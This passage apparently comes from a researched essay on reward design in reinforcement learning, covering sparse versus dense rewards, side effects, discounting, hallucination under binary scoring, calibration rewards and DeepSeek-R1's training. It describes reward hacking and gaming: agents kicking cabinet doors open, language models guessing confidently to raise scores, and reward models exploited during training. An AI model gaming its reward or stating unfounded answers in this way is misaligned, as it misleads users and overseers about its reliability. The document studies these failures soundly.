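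The participants chose a learning algorithm, its settings and a reward for each of four states: hungry and thirsty, hungry but not thirsty, fed but thirsty, and fed and not thirsty. The true metric corresponds to rewards of 0, 0, 1 and 1, in that order. Booth and colleagues call it sparse, although it gives a reward on every fed step rather than once at the end. All the available algorithms could learn from it, so the participants didn't need to add anything, but 97 percent of them did.

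Booth and colleagues call a reward function an invalid task specification if its optimal policy does worse than the optimal policy for the true metric. To test this, they computed the optimal policy for each participant's reward and discount factor, ran it for 100 episodes and compared the number of fed steps. A reward had to pass for every placement of the food and water, and the rewards of 16 of the 30 participants failed. The test measures faithfulness at the optimum and uses no learning algorithm, so poor training cannot explain these failures.

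The usual mistake, made by 83 percent of the participants, was to rate how good each state is in itself. One of them chose −1 for hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for fed but thirsty, and 1 for fed and not thirsty. With these rewards, the optimal policy is to stand at the water and drink indefinitely, which earns 0.3 at most steps. Going for food is risky. If the food is nine steps away, as it can be on the smaller of the study's two grids, the agent has only a 0.9⁹, or 39 percent, chance of arriving without being thirsty. The corridor with its bonus for progress had a similar fault. Only 30 percent of the participants mentioned that rewards add up over time.

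Many of the invalid rewards worked in some layouts. When the food and water were in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 rewards were valid, compared with 14 when they were in opposite corners. A designer who tested an invalid reward only in a layout where it worked would not have noticed the problem.

The true metric passes this test by definition, so the experiment can't show that sparse rewards are faithful in general. It does show how readily trained people replace a correct reward with an incorrect one, at least in an hour's work on one gridworld. The set-up may have encouraged this, because the designers of the ten best-performing agents received a bonus of 10 dollars.

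### Rewards that suit one algorithm

Booth and colleagues then tested how well agents learn from different rewards. They trained Q-learning agents on 5,196 combinations of the four numbers and ranked the combinations by how many fed steps the agents accumulated during training. The rankings with discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.07 (1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones). Changing the discount factor arguably changes the task too, but changing the learning rate, which only sets the size of each update, gave a correlation of only 0.11.

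Switching algorithms had a similar effect. Across 107 rewards that participants wrote, the correlations between pairs of algorithms ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. One of these rewards produced about 46 fed steps per episode with the algorithm DDQN and almost none with A2C. The true metric was the best of the 107 for A2C and PPO, but not for DDQN or Q-learning. Whether a perfectly faithful reward is the best one to train on can therefore depend on the algorithm.

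The participants' choices showed the same problem, which Booth and colleagues call overfitting. They looked at 22 people who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in at least the easiest layout. Fifteen of them (68 percent) had earlier tried a reward that clearly beat their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. This criterion is fairly easy to meet, because the earlier reward has to win by only four fed steps per episode with a single algorithm, so the low correlations are stronger evidence.

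### Minus one per step

*Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning* (Vasan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared three rewards on Reacher, a simulated task in which a two-jointed arm moves its fingertip to a target.

| Reward | Outside the target | Inside the target | The episode ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guiding | minus the distance to the target | 1 per step | after 1,000 steps |
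| Contact | 0 | 1 per step | after 1,000 steps |
| Minimum-time | −1 per step | −1 per step until the fingertip has almost stopped | when the fingertip has almost stopped in the target |

The guiding reward is dense, while the minimum-time reward is sparse, like the step penalty in Knox's gridworld. Vasan and colleagues trained 30 agents on each reward. The guiding-reward agents learned fastest, and the minimum-time agents learned slowest and most erratically. But after training, the minimum-time agents reached the target about three times as fast as the others in an easy version of the task and about twice as fast in a hard version with a smaller target. They also stayed in the target longer.

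Vasan and colleagues then scored all the agents on the dense guiding reward. The minimum-time agents did about as well as the agents trained on that reward in the easy version, and better in the hard one. In the hard version, then, the dense reward gave the better policy a higher score, but training on that reward failed to find it. This is a problem with learning, and isn't evidence that the dense reward described the task badly.

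Sparsity alone cannot explain the advantage either. The contact reward also gives no feedback on the way to the target, but agents trained on it scored lower on that same reward than the minimum-time agents did. Unlike the other two rewards, the minimum-time task explicitly penalizes every step of delay and requires the fingertip to nearly stop. Adding the same stopping condition to the guiding reward would show how much of the advantage comes from that condition.

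### Reaching the goal by chance

An agent that receives −1 at every step learns little until it has reached the goal a few times. Vasan and colleagues therefore counted how often an untrained agent, acting at random, reached the goal in 20,000 steps. The agent later learned better when this count was higher.

The count depends on the time limit after which the agent starts again from a new position. A short limit can cut off promising attempts, and a long one can leave the agent stuck somewhere useless. In most benchmarks the limit ends the episode, but Vasan and colleagues let the episode continue after a restart and add a penalty for the time the restart takes. With a limit of 100 steps and a penalty of 20 per restart, an agent that runs out of time three times and then succeeds in 25 steps has a return of −385. The designer can therefore adjust the limit to help learning without changing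 what counts as success.

Their rule of thumb was that ten chance successes in 20,000 steps are enough. Each policy update uses 256 stored steps, so at that rate about one update in eight includes a success.

They tested the rule on four robots that learned from camera images. A UR5 arm moved its fingertip to a red blob on a screen, and a Franka arm moved its camera towards a bean bag. Of the two wheeled robots, a Create drove to a sticky note and a small Anki Vector drove to a charger. For the Franka arm, time limits of three and six seconds each gave about 13 chance successes, while 30 seconds gave about 8. Each task met the threshold with a suitable time limit, and all four robots learned. The Vector needed 4.4 hours of operation and the others needed at most 1.25 hours, not counting restarts and battery charging.

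The robot experiments compared sparse and dense rewards only on the two arms, where the minimum-time policies were only marginally faster. These experiments are good evidence that agents can learn from a sparse reward when random behaviour sometimes succeeds. The evidence that sparse rewards lead to much better behaviour comes from the simulated arm.

### Tasks with several stages

Random behaviour almost never succeeds when a task has several difficult steps. In *DrS*, Mu, Liu and Su (2024) studied three kinds of simulated task: picking up and placing an object, turning on a tap, and opening a cabinet door. Their sparse baseline gave more feedback than a success-only reward because it rewarded the agent according to the stage it had reached, such as having grasped the door handle. Agents trained on it still had only limited success within the training budget. Results also varied widely when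 the agents started from a policy already trained to handle similar objects.

Mu and colleagues filled the gaps between stages with a learned reward. For each stage k they trained a classifier Dₖ to distinguish attempts that got past the stage from attempts that didn't. The reward for a state s in stage k is

R(s) = k + ⅓ tanh(Dₖ(s)).

Because tanh always lies between −1 and 1, a state in stage 2 earns between 1.67 and 2.33, and any state in stage 3 earns more. In the picking task, Mu and colleagues learned the reward on 74 objects and used it to train new agents on 1,600 others. The learned reward beat the sparse baseline in all three kinds of task and matched the benchmark's handwritten dense reward in two. The handwritten reward for opening a cabinet is over 100 lines of code. When they removed the intermediate stages from the picking task and used only the final success signal, the learned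 reward failed to train agents on new objects.

Their formula ranks states, as most of the participants in Hungry Thirsty did, so it doesn't guarantee the right optimal policy. But a faithful reward is of little use if agents can't learn from it, and with this formula the agents completed many tasks that they rarely completed with the sparser reward.

In *Deep Black-Box Reinforcement Learning with Movement Primitives*, Otto, Celik and colleagues (2022) found a similar divide among 50 simulated manipulation tasks. Their method chooses a whole motion at the start of an episode instead of one action at a time. Trained only on the reward from the last step, it solved half the tasks without failure, a larger share than PPO did with the full dense reward. It did poorly on tasks with subgoals, such as picking an object out of a bin.

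Mu and colleagues removed all single-door cabinets from their experiment because agents trained with the sparse reward readily learned to open them by kicking the side of the door, which was not the intended solution.

### Dense first, then sparse

A dense reward usually requires the robot to measure its progress, and measurements contain errors. In *Balance Between Efficient and Effective Learning*, Luo, Dong and colleagues (2020) simulated an arm that located a block with a single camera. A neural network estimated the block's position with an average error of about 1.4 centimetres, so a dense reward based on distance to the block was slightly wrong, while the sparse reward for touching the block was exact. Luo and colleagues trained the arm on the dense reward for a set number of episodes and then switched to the sparse one.

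In a task that required lifting the block, the success rate was 60 percent with the sparse reward, 65 percent with the dense reward and 99 percent with the switch. In a simpler reaching task, with the camera turned 10 degrees out of position, the success rate was 33 percent with the sparse reward alone and 100 percent with the switch.

An agent trained on the same dense reward, but computed from exact positions, lifted about as well as the agent that switched. The formula therefore described the task well enough, and the problem was in the measurements. Each condition had three training runs, and the "sparse" lifting reward also gave credit for touching and grasping the block.

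The method also needs a reliable success check, which is easier to get in a simulator than on a real robot. In *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State*, Lin, Baweja and Held (2019) found that in a simulated reaching task, mistakenly rewarding failures hurt learning far more than failing to reward some successes.

### A slow arm and a single jump

Otto and colleagues noticed that sparse rewards also changed how a robot moved. They trained a simulated arm with five joints to reach a point, and a simulated Franka arm to push a box into position. The dense reward subtracted the remaining distance at every step, while the sparse reward subtracted it only at the last step, with a larger weight. At similar precision, motions learned from the sparse reward used about a hundredth as much energy as those learned from the dense reward in the reaching task, and about a tenth as much in the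 pushing task. They were slow and smooth and arrived just before time ran out. With the dense reward, the arm moved quickly to the target and stayed there.

Otto and colleagues had asked for energy saving, but not slowness, by penalizing the squared motor commands at every step in both rewards. The sparse reward has no penalty for arriving late, so the motion with the lowest total penalty uses nearly all the time available. Simple physics gives a rough estimate of the possible saving. If a frictionless object takes twice as long to cover the same distance, it needs a quarter of the acceleration, and the squared force summed over the whole move falls to an eighth. Taking 4.6 times as long would reduce that sum about a hundredfold.

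The dense reward also favors speed, because it penalizes every time step the arm spends away from the target. This makes it more faithful than the sparse reward if the designer wants a robot to clear a conveyor belt as fast as possible, but less faithful if the robot only has to be in place by a deadline.

The reward accounts for only part of the smoothness. The reaching task's sparse reward also penalised speed at the last step, to prevent overshooting. Otto and colleagues' method builds each motion from smooth curves whatever the reward, and their main energy comparison was between this method with the sparse reward and PPO with the dense one. The method also needed two to three times as much training data as methods that choose one action at a time.

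Their jumping experiment is a clearer case of a dense reward that specifies the wrong task. A simulated one-legged robot had to jump as high as possible and land on a target. Otto and colleagues gave a reward at the end of each episode for the greatest height reached. Algorithms that choose one action at a time need a reward for each step, so for these they wrote a dense version that rewarded the current height, and tuned it extensively. The robots trained on the dense reward jumped several times per episode, which adds up to more height in total. The robot trained on the end-of-episode reward jumped once, about 20 centimetres higher. However, the better reward was not enough on its own, since two other methods trained on it did not reliably learn to jump high.

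### Using two rewards

A designer has to trade faithfulness against ease of learning only if the same reward must both state the task and train the agent. Booth and colleagues recommend defining one reward to state the task and another to train the agent, with the second tuned like the learning rate or any other setting of the algorithm. The designer can then train on whatever dense reward works and judge the result by the true metric. A dense reward that does not come from potential-based shaping may have the wrong optimal policy, but the designer will detect the resulting behaviour if they test the agent against the true metric in enough situations.

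The training reward would need revising whenever the algorithm changes. The experiments here date from 2019 to 2024, and newer algorithms may need more or less help from dense rewards than those did. The invalid rewards in Hungry Thirsty would remain invalid under any algorithm, because their optimal policies are wrong.

Defining the reward twice also assumes that the designer can write down the true metric. Booth and colleagues chose a task where this is possible, and they acknowledge that it is hard in many others. Checking that the cabinet door is open is simple and exact, but a robot that kicks the door open also passes the check.

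## What a success-only reward leaves out and what it adds

A robot that kicks a cabinet door open has opened it, so the success check is right to accept the result. The problem is the third premise of the argument for rewarding only success, that such a reward matches the real aim exactly. Even if the check recognises success perfectly, as assumed earlier, a success-only reward gives the same score to successes that the designer would rank differently. Because training maximises an expected, usually discounted total, the reward also ranks behaviours by speed and risk in ways that she may never have considered.

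### The vase in the way

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the robot is rewarded only for moving the box, it will probably knock over the vase. An objective that covers one aspect of a large environment "may implicitly express indifference" to the rest, so the robot may do a lot of damage for even a tiny advantage. Amodei and colleagues expect such side effects to be harmful on average, because they disturb an arrangement that people may have chosen.

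"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" describes a robot that is rewarded only for moving a box across a room and will probably knock over a vase in its path. The paper treats this as a separate problem from reward hacking, since the robot really does move the box. The return is 1 whenever the box arrives, regardless of what the robot breaks, how much energy it uses, how much noise it makes or whom it pushes aside.

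A reward that ignores the vase doesn't by itself lead the robot to break it, though. If the robot is certain to deliver the box by either path and there is no discounting, both paths return 1, and which one it learns depends on the algorithm. With discounting, the path through the vase has a slightly higher return because it gets the box delivered sooner, and that small advantage is enough to make the robot prefer it.

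### Fast or reliable

A reward of 1 for reaching a goal has an expected discounted value of E[γᴺ], where N is the number of steps the agent takes to get there. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, use this formula to measure how easily an agent can reach a state. When γ = 1, it is simply the probability of success, as with the undiscounted chess reward. (It discounts the reward once more than the earlier definition of the return does, which doesn't affect any ranking.)

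With γ = 0.99, the robot takes a 20-step path that breaks the vase rather than a 22-step path around it, because the shorter path has a discounted return of 0.818 and the longer one has a return of 0.802.

Discounting can also favour speed over reliability, as in the chess example. Suppose one route takes 50 steps and succeeds 90 percent of the time, while another takes 70 steps and succeeds 99 percent of the time. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the quick route is worth 0.9 × 0.99⁵⁰ = 0.545 and the reliable one 0.99 × 0.99⁷⁰ = 0.490. Without discounting, they are worth 0.90 and 0.99. The reliable route has the higher value only when γ is above about 0.9952.

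With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a delay of 20 steps reduces the value of a success by 18 percent. The agent would therefore prefer a route that is 20 steps faster and succeeds 82 percent of the time to a slower one that always succeeds. How long 20 steps last depends on how often the robot acts, and Vasan and colleagues give 10 to 125 actions per second as the usual range. A two-second delay reduces the reward's value by 18 percent at 10 actions per second and by 92 percent at 125. An engineer who speeds up the controller without adjusting γ also changes how much risk the robot should take to save time, probably without meaning to.

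Setting γ to 1 isn't neutral either, because an undiscounted success reward gives the same expected return to an agent that arrives after 50 steps and an equally reliable one that arrives after 50,000. The designer could set a deadline instead, but then the agent has no reason to arrive any earlier, as with the slow arm that reached its target just before time ran out.

### A cost for every step

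Vasan and colleagues' reward of −1 per step avoids this problem because it penalizes delay without discounting. They consider this an advantage over a discounted reward for success. But the reward works only if failure doesn't end the episode.

Suppose a walking robot receives −1 per step until it reaches a door, and the episode also ends if it falls. Falling at step 5 gives a total reward of −5, while reaching the door at step 50 gives −50. The robot therefore does best by falling as soon as it can, even if the check identifies every fall correctly.

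Vasan and colleagues avoid this by ending an episode only on success. The same rule would work for falls, since a robot that has to get up and carry on gains nothing by falling.

The other remedy is a penalty for falling, whose size the designer has to choose. A penalty above 45 ranks a certain success at step 50 above a fall at step 5. But early in training the robot may reach the door only one time in ten. If its other attempts end in a fall at step 50, trying returns −50 − 0.9P on average, where P is the penalty, and falling at step 5 returns −5 − P. Trying is better only if P is above 450. With a penalty that large, the trained robot would take four extra steps to lower its risk of falling by one percentage point, which the designer may or may not want.

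### Guessing

Developers often train language models to answer questions by giving them a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. This is the standard form of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automatic check of the final output determines the reward. If a model has a 30 percent chance of being right, guessing has an expected reward of 0.3, while saying "I don't know" gets 0. If the same check is used but a wrong answer gets a reward of −1, guessing has an expected reward of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, so saying "I don't know" is better.

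Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this kind of scoring helps explain why models confidently state plausible falsehoods. They prove that when a right answer scores 1 and both errors and abstentions score 0, abstaining is never optimal, whatever the model believes. The proof, which they call trivial, is that some answer always has a chance of being right, so guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining. In one example, they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

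Kalai and colleagues show that some of these errors arise before any reinforcement learning, when a model learns to imitate a large body of text, even if the text contains no errors. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the text appear only once, for example, the model can be expected to get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach it to admit ignorance, but developers want their models to do well on tests that discourage this. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

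Their argument is mainly about these benchmarks, but the same arithmetic applies when a developer uses the score as a training reward. IBM's *The hidden incentives driving AI hallucinations* describes a comparison on SimpleQA, a test of factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini scored higher on accuracy than a small GPT-5 model, but it guessed much more readily and gave wrong answers to three quarters of the questions. The GPT-5 model declined to answer more often and made fewer errors.

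Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how confident it must be before it answers. If the threshold is t, a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses t/(1 − t) points, and abstaining earns 0. If the model has probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. A threshold of 50 percent gives a penalty of 1, and 90 percent gives 9. They want the threshold stated in the question because otherwise which model scores best depends on an unstated penalty, with higher penalties favoring models that answer less often.

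*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026) is a peer-reviewed version of the argument by the same authors. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that their analysis gives two causes of hallucination, a model's inability to recall a fact and its incentive not to abstain, but does not separate them by experiment. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) points to other explanations, citing a proof that no language model can be free of hallucination on all inputs and evidence that human raters prefer answers that agree with them. Binary scoring clearly favours guessing, but it is unclear how much hallucination results from it.

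Rewarding models for abstaining seems to help. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) added a reward for "I don't know" to RLVR. Moderate values of this reward significantly reduced wrong answers without severely harming performance, particularly in larger models.

However, a better-specified reward can be harder to learn from. If a wrong answer loses 1 point and a model is right 30 percent of the time, it does best by always abstaining. Once it does, every attempt scores 0, and the algorithm has no better attempts to reinforce. The model may then never improve enough to make answering worthwhile. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) proposes a fix for this kind of collapse.

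### Rewarding honest confidence

Instead of choosing between answering and abstaining, a model can answer and state how sure it is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train models to do this with the reward

R = c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the model's stated confidence between 0 and 1. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of how good a forecast is.

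If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence q equals p, and it then equals p². A model therefore maximizes its expected reward by stating its confidence honestly and by choosing the answer most likely to be right, because p² rises with p. Damani and colleagues prove both points. The table gives the expected rewards for a model with a 30 percent chance of being right. In the last two rows, "I don't know" counts as a wrong answer with zero confidence.

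| Reward | "I don't know" | Guess, claiming certainty | Guess, claiming 30 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if right, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 1 if right, −1 if wrong | 0 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Correctness with a Brier penalty | 0 | −0.4 | 0.09 |
| Correctness with a logarithmic penalty | 0 | minus infinity | −0.31 |

The last row uses the logarithmic penalty, another standard measure of forecasts. It also makes honest confidence optimal for any given answer, but it can grow without limit and outweigh the point for being right. A model that is less than about 65 percent sure then does best to give a deliberately wrong answer and report no confidence in it. Damani and colleagues show that preventing this requires a penalty that is small enough relative to the reward for a right answer, as the Brier score is.

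They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small language model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from more than one paragraph. They had removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often had to answer without enough information. They measured calibration error, the average gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy.

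With the binary reward, accuracy on HotpotQA was 63.0 percent and calibration error was 0.37. A model that assigned 100 percent confidence to every answer would have had the same calibration error, because 37 percent of the answers were wrong. Stated confidence was also no better than chance at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. With the Brier term, accuracy was 62.1 percent and calibration error fell to 0.03. On maths problems, calibration error fell from 0.26 to 0.10, again with almost the same accuracy.

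The comparison is somewhat unfair to the binary reward, because the model trained on it was not asked to state its confidence until it was tested. Prompting that model to analyse its uncertainty first reduced its calibration error only to 0.34, but a separate network trained to judge its answers reduced the error to 0.07. Binary training did not make calibration worse on HotpotQA itself, where the untrained model had an error of 0.53, but it raised the error on six other datasets from 0.40 to 0.46. Training with the Brier term gave an error of 0.21 on those six datasets, which Damani and colleagues acknowledge is still high.

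Later work supports the method with reservations. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) stresses that the proof assumes training finds the best possible policy, so the reward provides the right incentive but doesn't guarantee a calibrated model. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) warns that rewarding a model on the single outcome that happened can encourage reasoning that merely rationalises outcomes. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the method by also using the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning.

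### Adding what is missing

A defender of success-only rewards can reply that none of these problems comes from sparseness, and that a designer who cares about vases or honest answers should include them in her definition of success. Amodei and colleagues mention the view that each designer is responsible for putting side effects into the objective, but they think a general solution is worth looking for.

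The reply is correct about guessing. The penalty for wrong answers and the Brier term both come once, at the end, and depend only on the final output, so the repaired rewards are as sparse as the original. Other kinds of reward have the same fault. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that learned reward models also favour confident answers, because the people whose judgements they imitate often do.

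The reply also works for the vase, because a vase that broke on the way is still broken when the robot finishes. "Box delivered and vase intact" is a check of the final state. But if the robot drove too fast or frightened somebody, the final state may not show it, so the check has to cover the whole run. The reward is still sparse, because it comes only at the end, but it is now a process reward, like the one for finishing a drive without breaking the speed limit. A defender who accepts it has given up the principle of rewarding results rather than methods.

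A pass-or-fail check also can't distinguish degrees of damage. If success requires every vase to be intact, a robot that has broken one can no longer earn the reward, so it has no reason to spare the others or deliver the box. The designer has to set a penalty for each kind of damage, for example by giving 1 for delivery and subtracting 0.2 per broken vase. Without discounting, the return is the same whether she subtracts the 0.2 at the end or when the vase breaks, so the sparse and dense versions specify the same task. The sparse version then no longer has the advantage of fewer numbers to get wrong. The dense version also lets the agent learn sooner which of its actions were mistakes.

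It is also hard to know when the list of penalties is complete. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, compare this to the frame problem, the old difficulty in artificial intelligence of specifying everything that an action does not change. The penalties also depend on what is at stake. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) gives the example of a robot that may knock over a vase to save a life, but may not knock over an inhabited building.

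Researchers have tried to avoid the list by penalising change in general, but the agent's behaviour then depends on what its effects are compared with. In their 2018 paper, Krakovna and colleagues describe a sushi restaurant where a dish moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer. If the penalty is for any departure from the starting state, the agent takes the dish off the belt to stop the customer from eating it. Comparing with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing removes that incentive but gives the agent a reason to undo its own work. An agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from the belt collects its reward and then puts the vase back to be smashed, because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing.

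Their 2020 paper adds an example of delayed damage. An agent leaves for the shop without closing the front door, and the wind knocks over a vase. If the penalty compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, the agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards, so it has no reason to close it. To give the agent a reason, the penalty has to use a comparison with doing nothing from the start of the episode.

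How much a designer has to add to the success criterion depends on the task. A home robot can do many kinds of damage on the way to its goal. A model answering a maths question can do much less, though its answer can still be overconfident, or correct but based on flawed reasoning.

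## Why DeepSeek-R1 was trained on rule-based outcome rewards

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained the language model DeepSeek-R1 and an experimental predecessor, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, largely by checking final answers. Both became very good at difficult maths, which looks like strong evidence for rewarding only success. However, the reasons *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives for not using neural networks to judge the reasoning have more to do with what computes the reward than with when the reward arrives.

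### Sixteen answers to one question

R1-Zero started as DeepSeek-V3-Base, a large model that had learned to continue text. Developers usually have such a model imitate worked solutions before starting reinforcement learning. DeepSeek skipped that step to see what reinforcement learning would produce by itself.

For each training question, the model writes 16 responses. The prompt template requires it to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its final answer between another. A program computes two equally weighted rewards for each response. The accuracy reward for a maths question is 1 if the final answer matches the reference answer and 0 if it doesn't, and for a programming problem it depends on whether the code passes a set of tests. The format reward is for putting the reasoning between the tags.

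The learning algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares the 16 answers with one another. An answer with reward r gets the advantage

A = (r − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. Suppose all 16 answers use the tags, four are right, and each reward is worth 1 point. The right answers score 2 and the wrong ones 1. The mean is 1.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each right answer has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. The format point doesn't change these advantages because every answer earned it.

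| Right answers out of 16 | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | 0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | – |

In GRPO, a rare success has a strong effect on the model, while a group in which every answer scores the same provides no learning signal. GRPO also limits how much a single update can change the model and penalizes the model for drifting from a reference copy of itself. DeepSeek periodically replaced this copy with the latest version because the model may change a great deal over thousands of steps.

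The advantage applies to the whole answer, so if the model makes a mistake, corrects it and reaches the right result, training reinforces the mistake along with the correction.

PPO, the more common algorithm, is meant to be more precise because it trains a second network to predict the final reward from a partial answer. DeepSeek points out that this prediction is especially hard for long reasoning, because the model may later revise or contradict what it wrote at first. On maths problems, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO when PPO used a common default setting that relies partly on these predictions. With a setting that relies more on the actual final reward, PPO did nearly as well as GRPO.

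PPO also usually applies the penalty for drifting as a dense reward, with a small deduction at every token (a word or part of a word). These deductions add up, so DeepSeek suspects they unintentionally discourage long answers. GRPO avoids this by keeping the penalty out of the reward.

### What R1-Zero learned

DeepSeek reported that R1-Zero's average accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent during training. The first version of *DeepSeek-R1* gave the final figure as 71.0 percent. On the hardest level of MATH, another set of competition problems, accuracy rose from about 55 to 90 percent.

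No part of the reward favoured any particular method. DeepSeek also avoided telling the model to reflect or to use certain strategies, because it wanted to see what would develop. During training, words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent. "Wait" was nearly absent at first and became common only after step 8,000. This is an advantage of leaving the method open, since a designer who rewarded specific steps might not have thought to reward this behaviour.

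Like the robots that had to reach a goal by chance, the model could learn only because it sometimes succeeded before training. If it has a 15.6 percent chance of answering a question correctly, at least one of 16 answers will be right about 93 percent of the time. With a 1 percent chance, that falls to 15 percent, and the model learns nothing about accuracy from most groups of 16 answers.

DeepSeek first tried models of 7 and 16 billion parameters, which did not improve meaningfully on AIME and became repetitive as their answers grew longer. But Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model specialised in maths, reached 22.3 percent on AIME 2024 after about 10,000 updates, compared with 7.9 percent for the ordinary instruction-following version of the same model. Size was therefore not the only obstacle, and the outcome reward seems to work best on a model that already has much of the necessary knowledge.

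R1-Zero also got worse at skills the reward did not measure. It scored 46.6 percent on IF-Eval, a test of whether a model follows explicit instructions, down from the base model's 58.6 percent. Its answers were hard to read and sometimes switched between languages.

### DeepSeek's reasons

DeepSeek says it avoided neural reward models, "whether outcome-based or process-based", for reasoning tasks because they are susceptible to reward hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning. It adds that retraining them takes a lot of computing power and complicates training. The first version of *DeepSeek-R1* also rejected both kinds, but made the weaker claim that such models "may suffer from reward hacking".

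DeepSeek did try a process reward model, a network that scores each step of the reasoning. The account of this attempt is the same in the first version and in an appendix to the current one, and it lists three problems:

- It is hard to define what counts as a single step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to judge whether a step is correct. Labels produced by a model may not be good enough, and people cannot label enough steps by hand.
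- A learned process reward "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and the developers then have to retrain it.

DeepSeek found the process reward model useful for choosing among finished answers and guiding a search, but its benefits during reinforcement learning were small compared with the extra computation it required. The company gives no measurements and warns that this failure does not show that the approach cannot work.

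The problems of defining and judging steps are specific to process rewards, but the risk of reward hacking and the need for retraining apply to any learned reward model. DeepSeek supports its claim that hacking is inevitable by citing a 2022 paper by Gao and colleagues. That paper studied learned reward models that score whole answers, so it is not evidence of the weaknesses particular to learned step scores.

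A second failed attempt used tree search, in which the model explores several continuations of a partial answer. A learned value model had to estimate how promising each partial answer was, and DeepSeek found it very hard to train an accurate enough one. An ideal shaping potential would be close to these estimates, so rewarding reasoning steps through potential-based shaping would present the same difficulty. With GRPO, such shaping would not help anyway, because it adds the same amount to the total reward of every answer to a question.

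DeepSeek wrote these explanations itself, after the event. In *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, Li and Chen (2026) reconstruct how several research projects developed, including R1 and its two abandoned branches. They point out that logs and publication dates can confirm the order of the steps, but not the reasons researchers give for them.

### Rewards for more than the answer

R1-Zero's reward depended partly on whether the model set out its reasoning in tags, so even this reward was not purely an outcome reward. Suppose that, in the group with four right answers, one of the four lacks the tags. It scores 1, the same as a wrong answer with tags, and its advantage is −0.48, so training makes it less likely although it is correct.

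DeepSeek wanted people to be able to use R1, so it first had the base model imitate thousands of readable examples of long reasoning. This put the knowledge into the initial policy, as Sutton and Barto advise. During the reinforcement learning that followed, the model's reasoning mixed languages, particularly when the training questions were in more than one. DeepSeek therefore added a language-consistency reward, the share of words in the reasoning that belong to the target language, directly to the accuracy reward.

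Taken at face value, that sum gives language a lot of weight. A model that answers 60 percent of questions correctly, with 70 percent of its words in the target language, has an expected reward of 0.6 + 0.7 = 1.3. A model that always uses the target language has a higher expected reward if it answers more than 30 percent correctly.

GRPO can also magnify small differences. If all 16 answers are wrong, but half have a consistency of 95 percent and half have 100 percent, their advantages are −1 and +1, the same as in a group where half the answers are right and half are wrong.

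DeepSeek compared training with and without the language reward on a 7-billion-parameter model that also mixed languages. Without the reward, language consistency gradually got worse. With it, consistency stayed stable, while performance was about the same on maths and only slightly lower on coding. DeepSeek accepted this loss because people prefer readable reasoning. It meant the reward to change which policy is best, as a penalty for driving too fast would for a delivery robot.

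After this stage, DeepSeek used the model to generate about 600,000 reasoning examples for further training by imitation. It kept only examples with correct answers and removed those whose reasoning contained mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. This selection also shaped the model's reasoning, without changing the reward.

The second stage of reinforcement learning covered general requests as well as reasoning tasks. No rule can check whether advice is helpful, so DeepSeek used reward models trained on ranked answers. The helpfulness model scored only the final summary, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning. The harmlessness model scored the whole response, including the reasoning.

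DeepSeek used these preference rewards only in the last 400 of the stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training on them can lead to reward hacking. A graph in *DeepSeek-R1* shows the reward from the helpfulness model rising while performance on Codeforces, a site for programming contests, falls. DeepSeek presents this as reward hacking, but the helpfulness model was never supposed to measure programming skill, and some of the decline could come from training on a different kind of task. A direct test of hacking would compare the helpfulness scores with people's judgements of the same responses.

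### Rules or outcomes

The case combines two choices, a rule instead of a learned judge and the final result instead of the steps.

| | Depends on the final result | Depends on the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Computed by a rule | Answer matching and test suites: the main reward | Format tags and language consistency: used |
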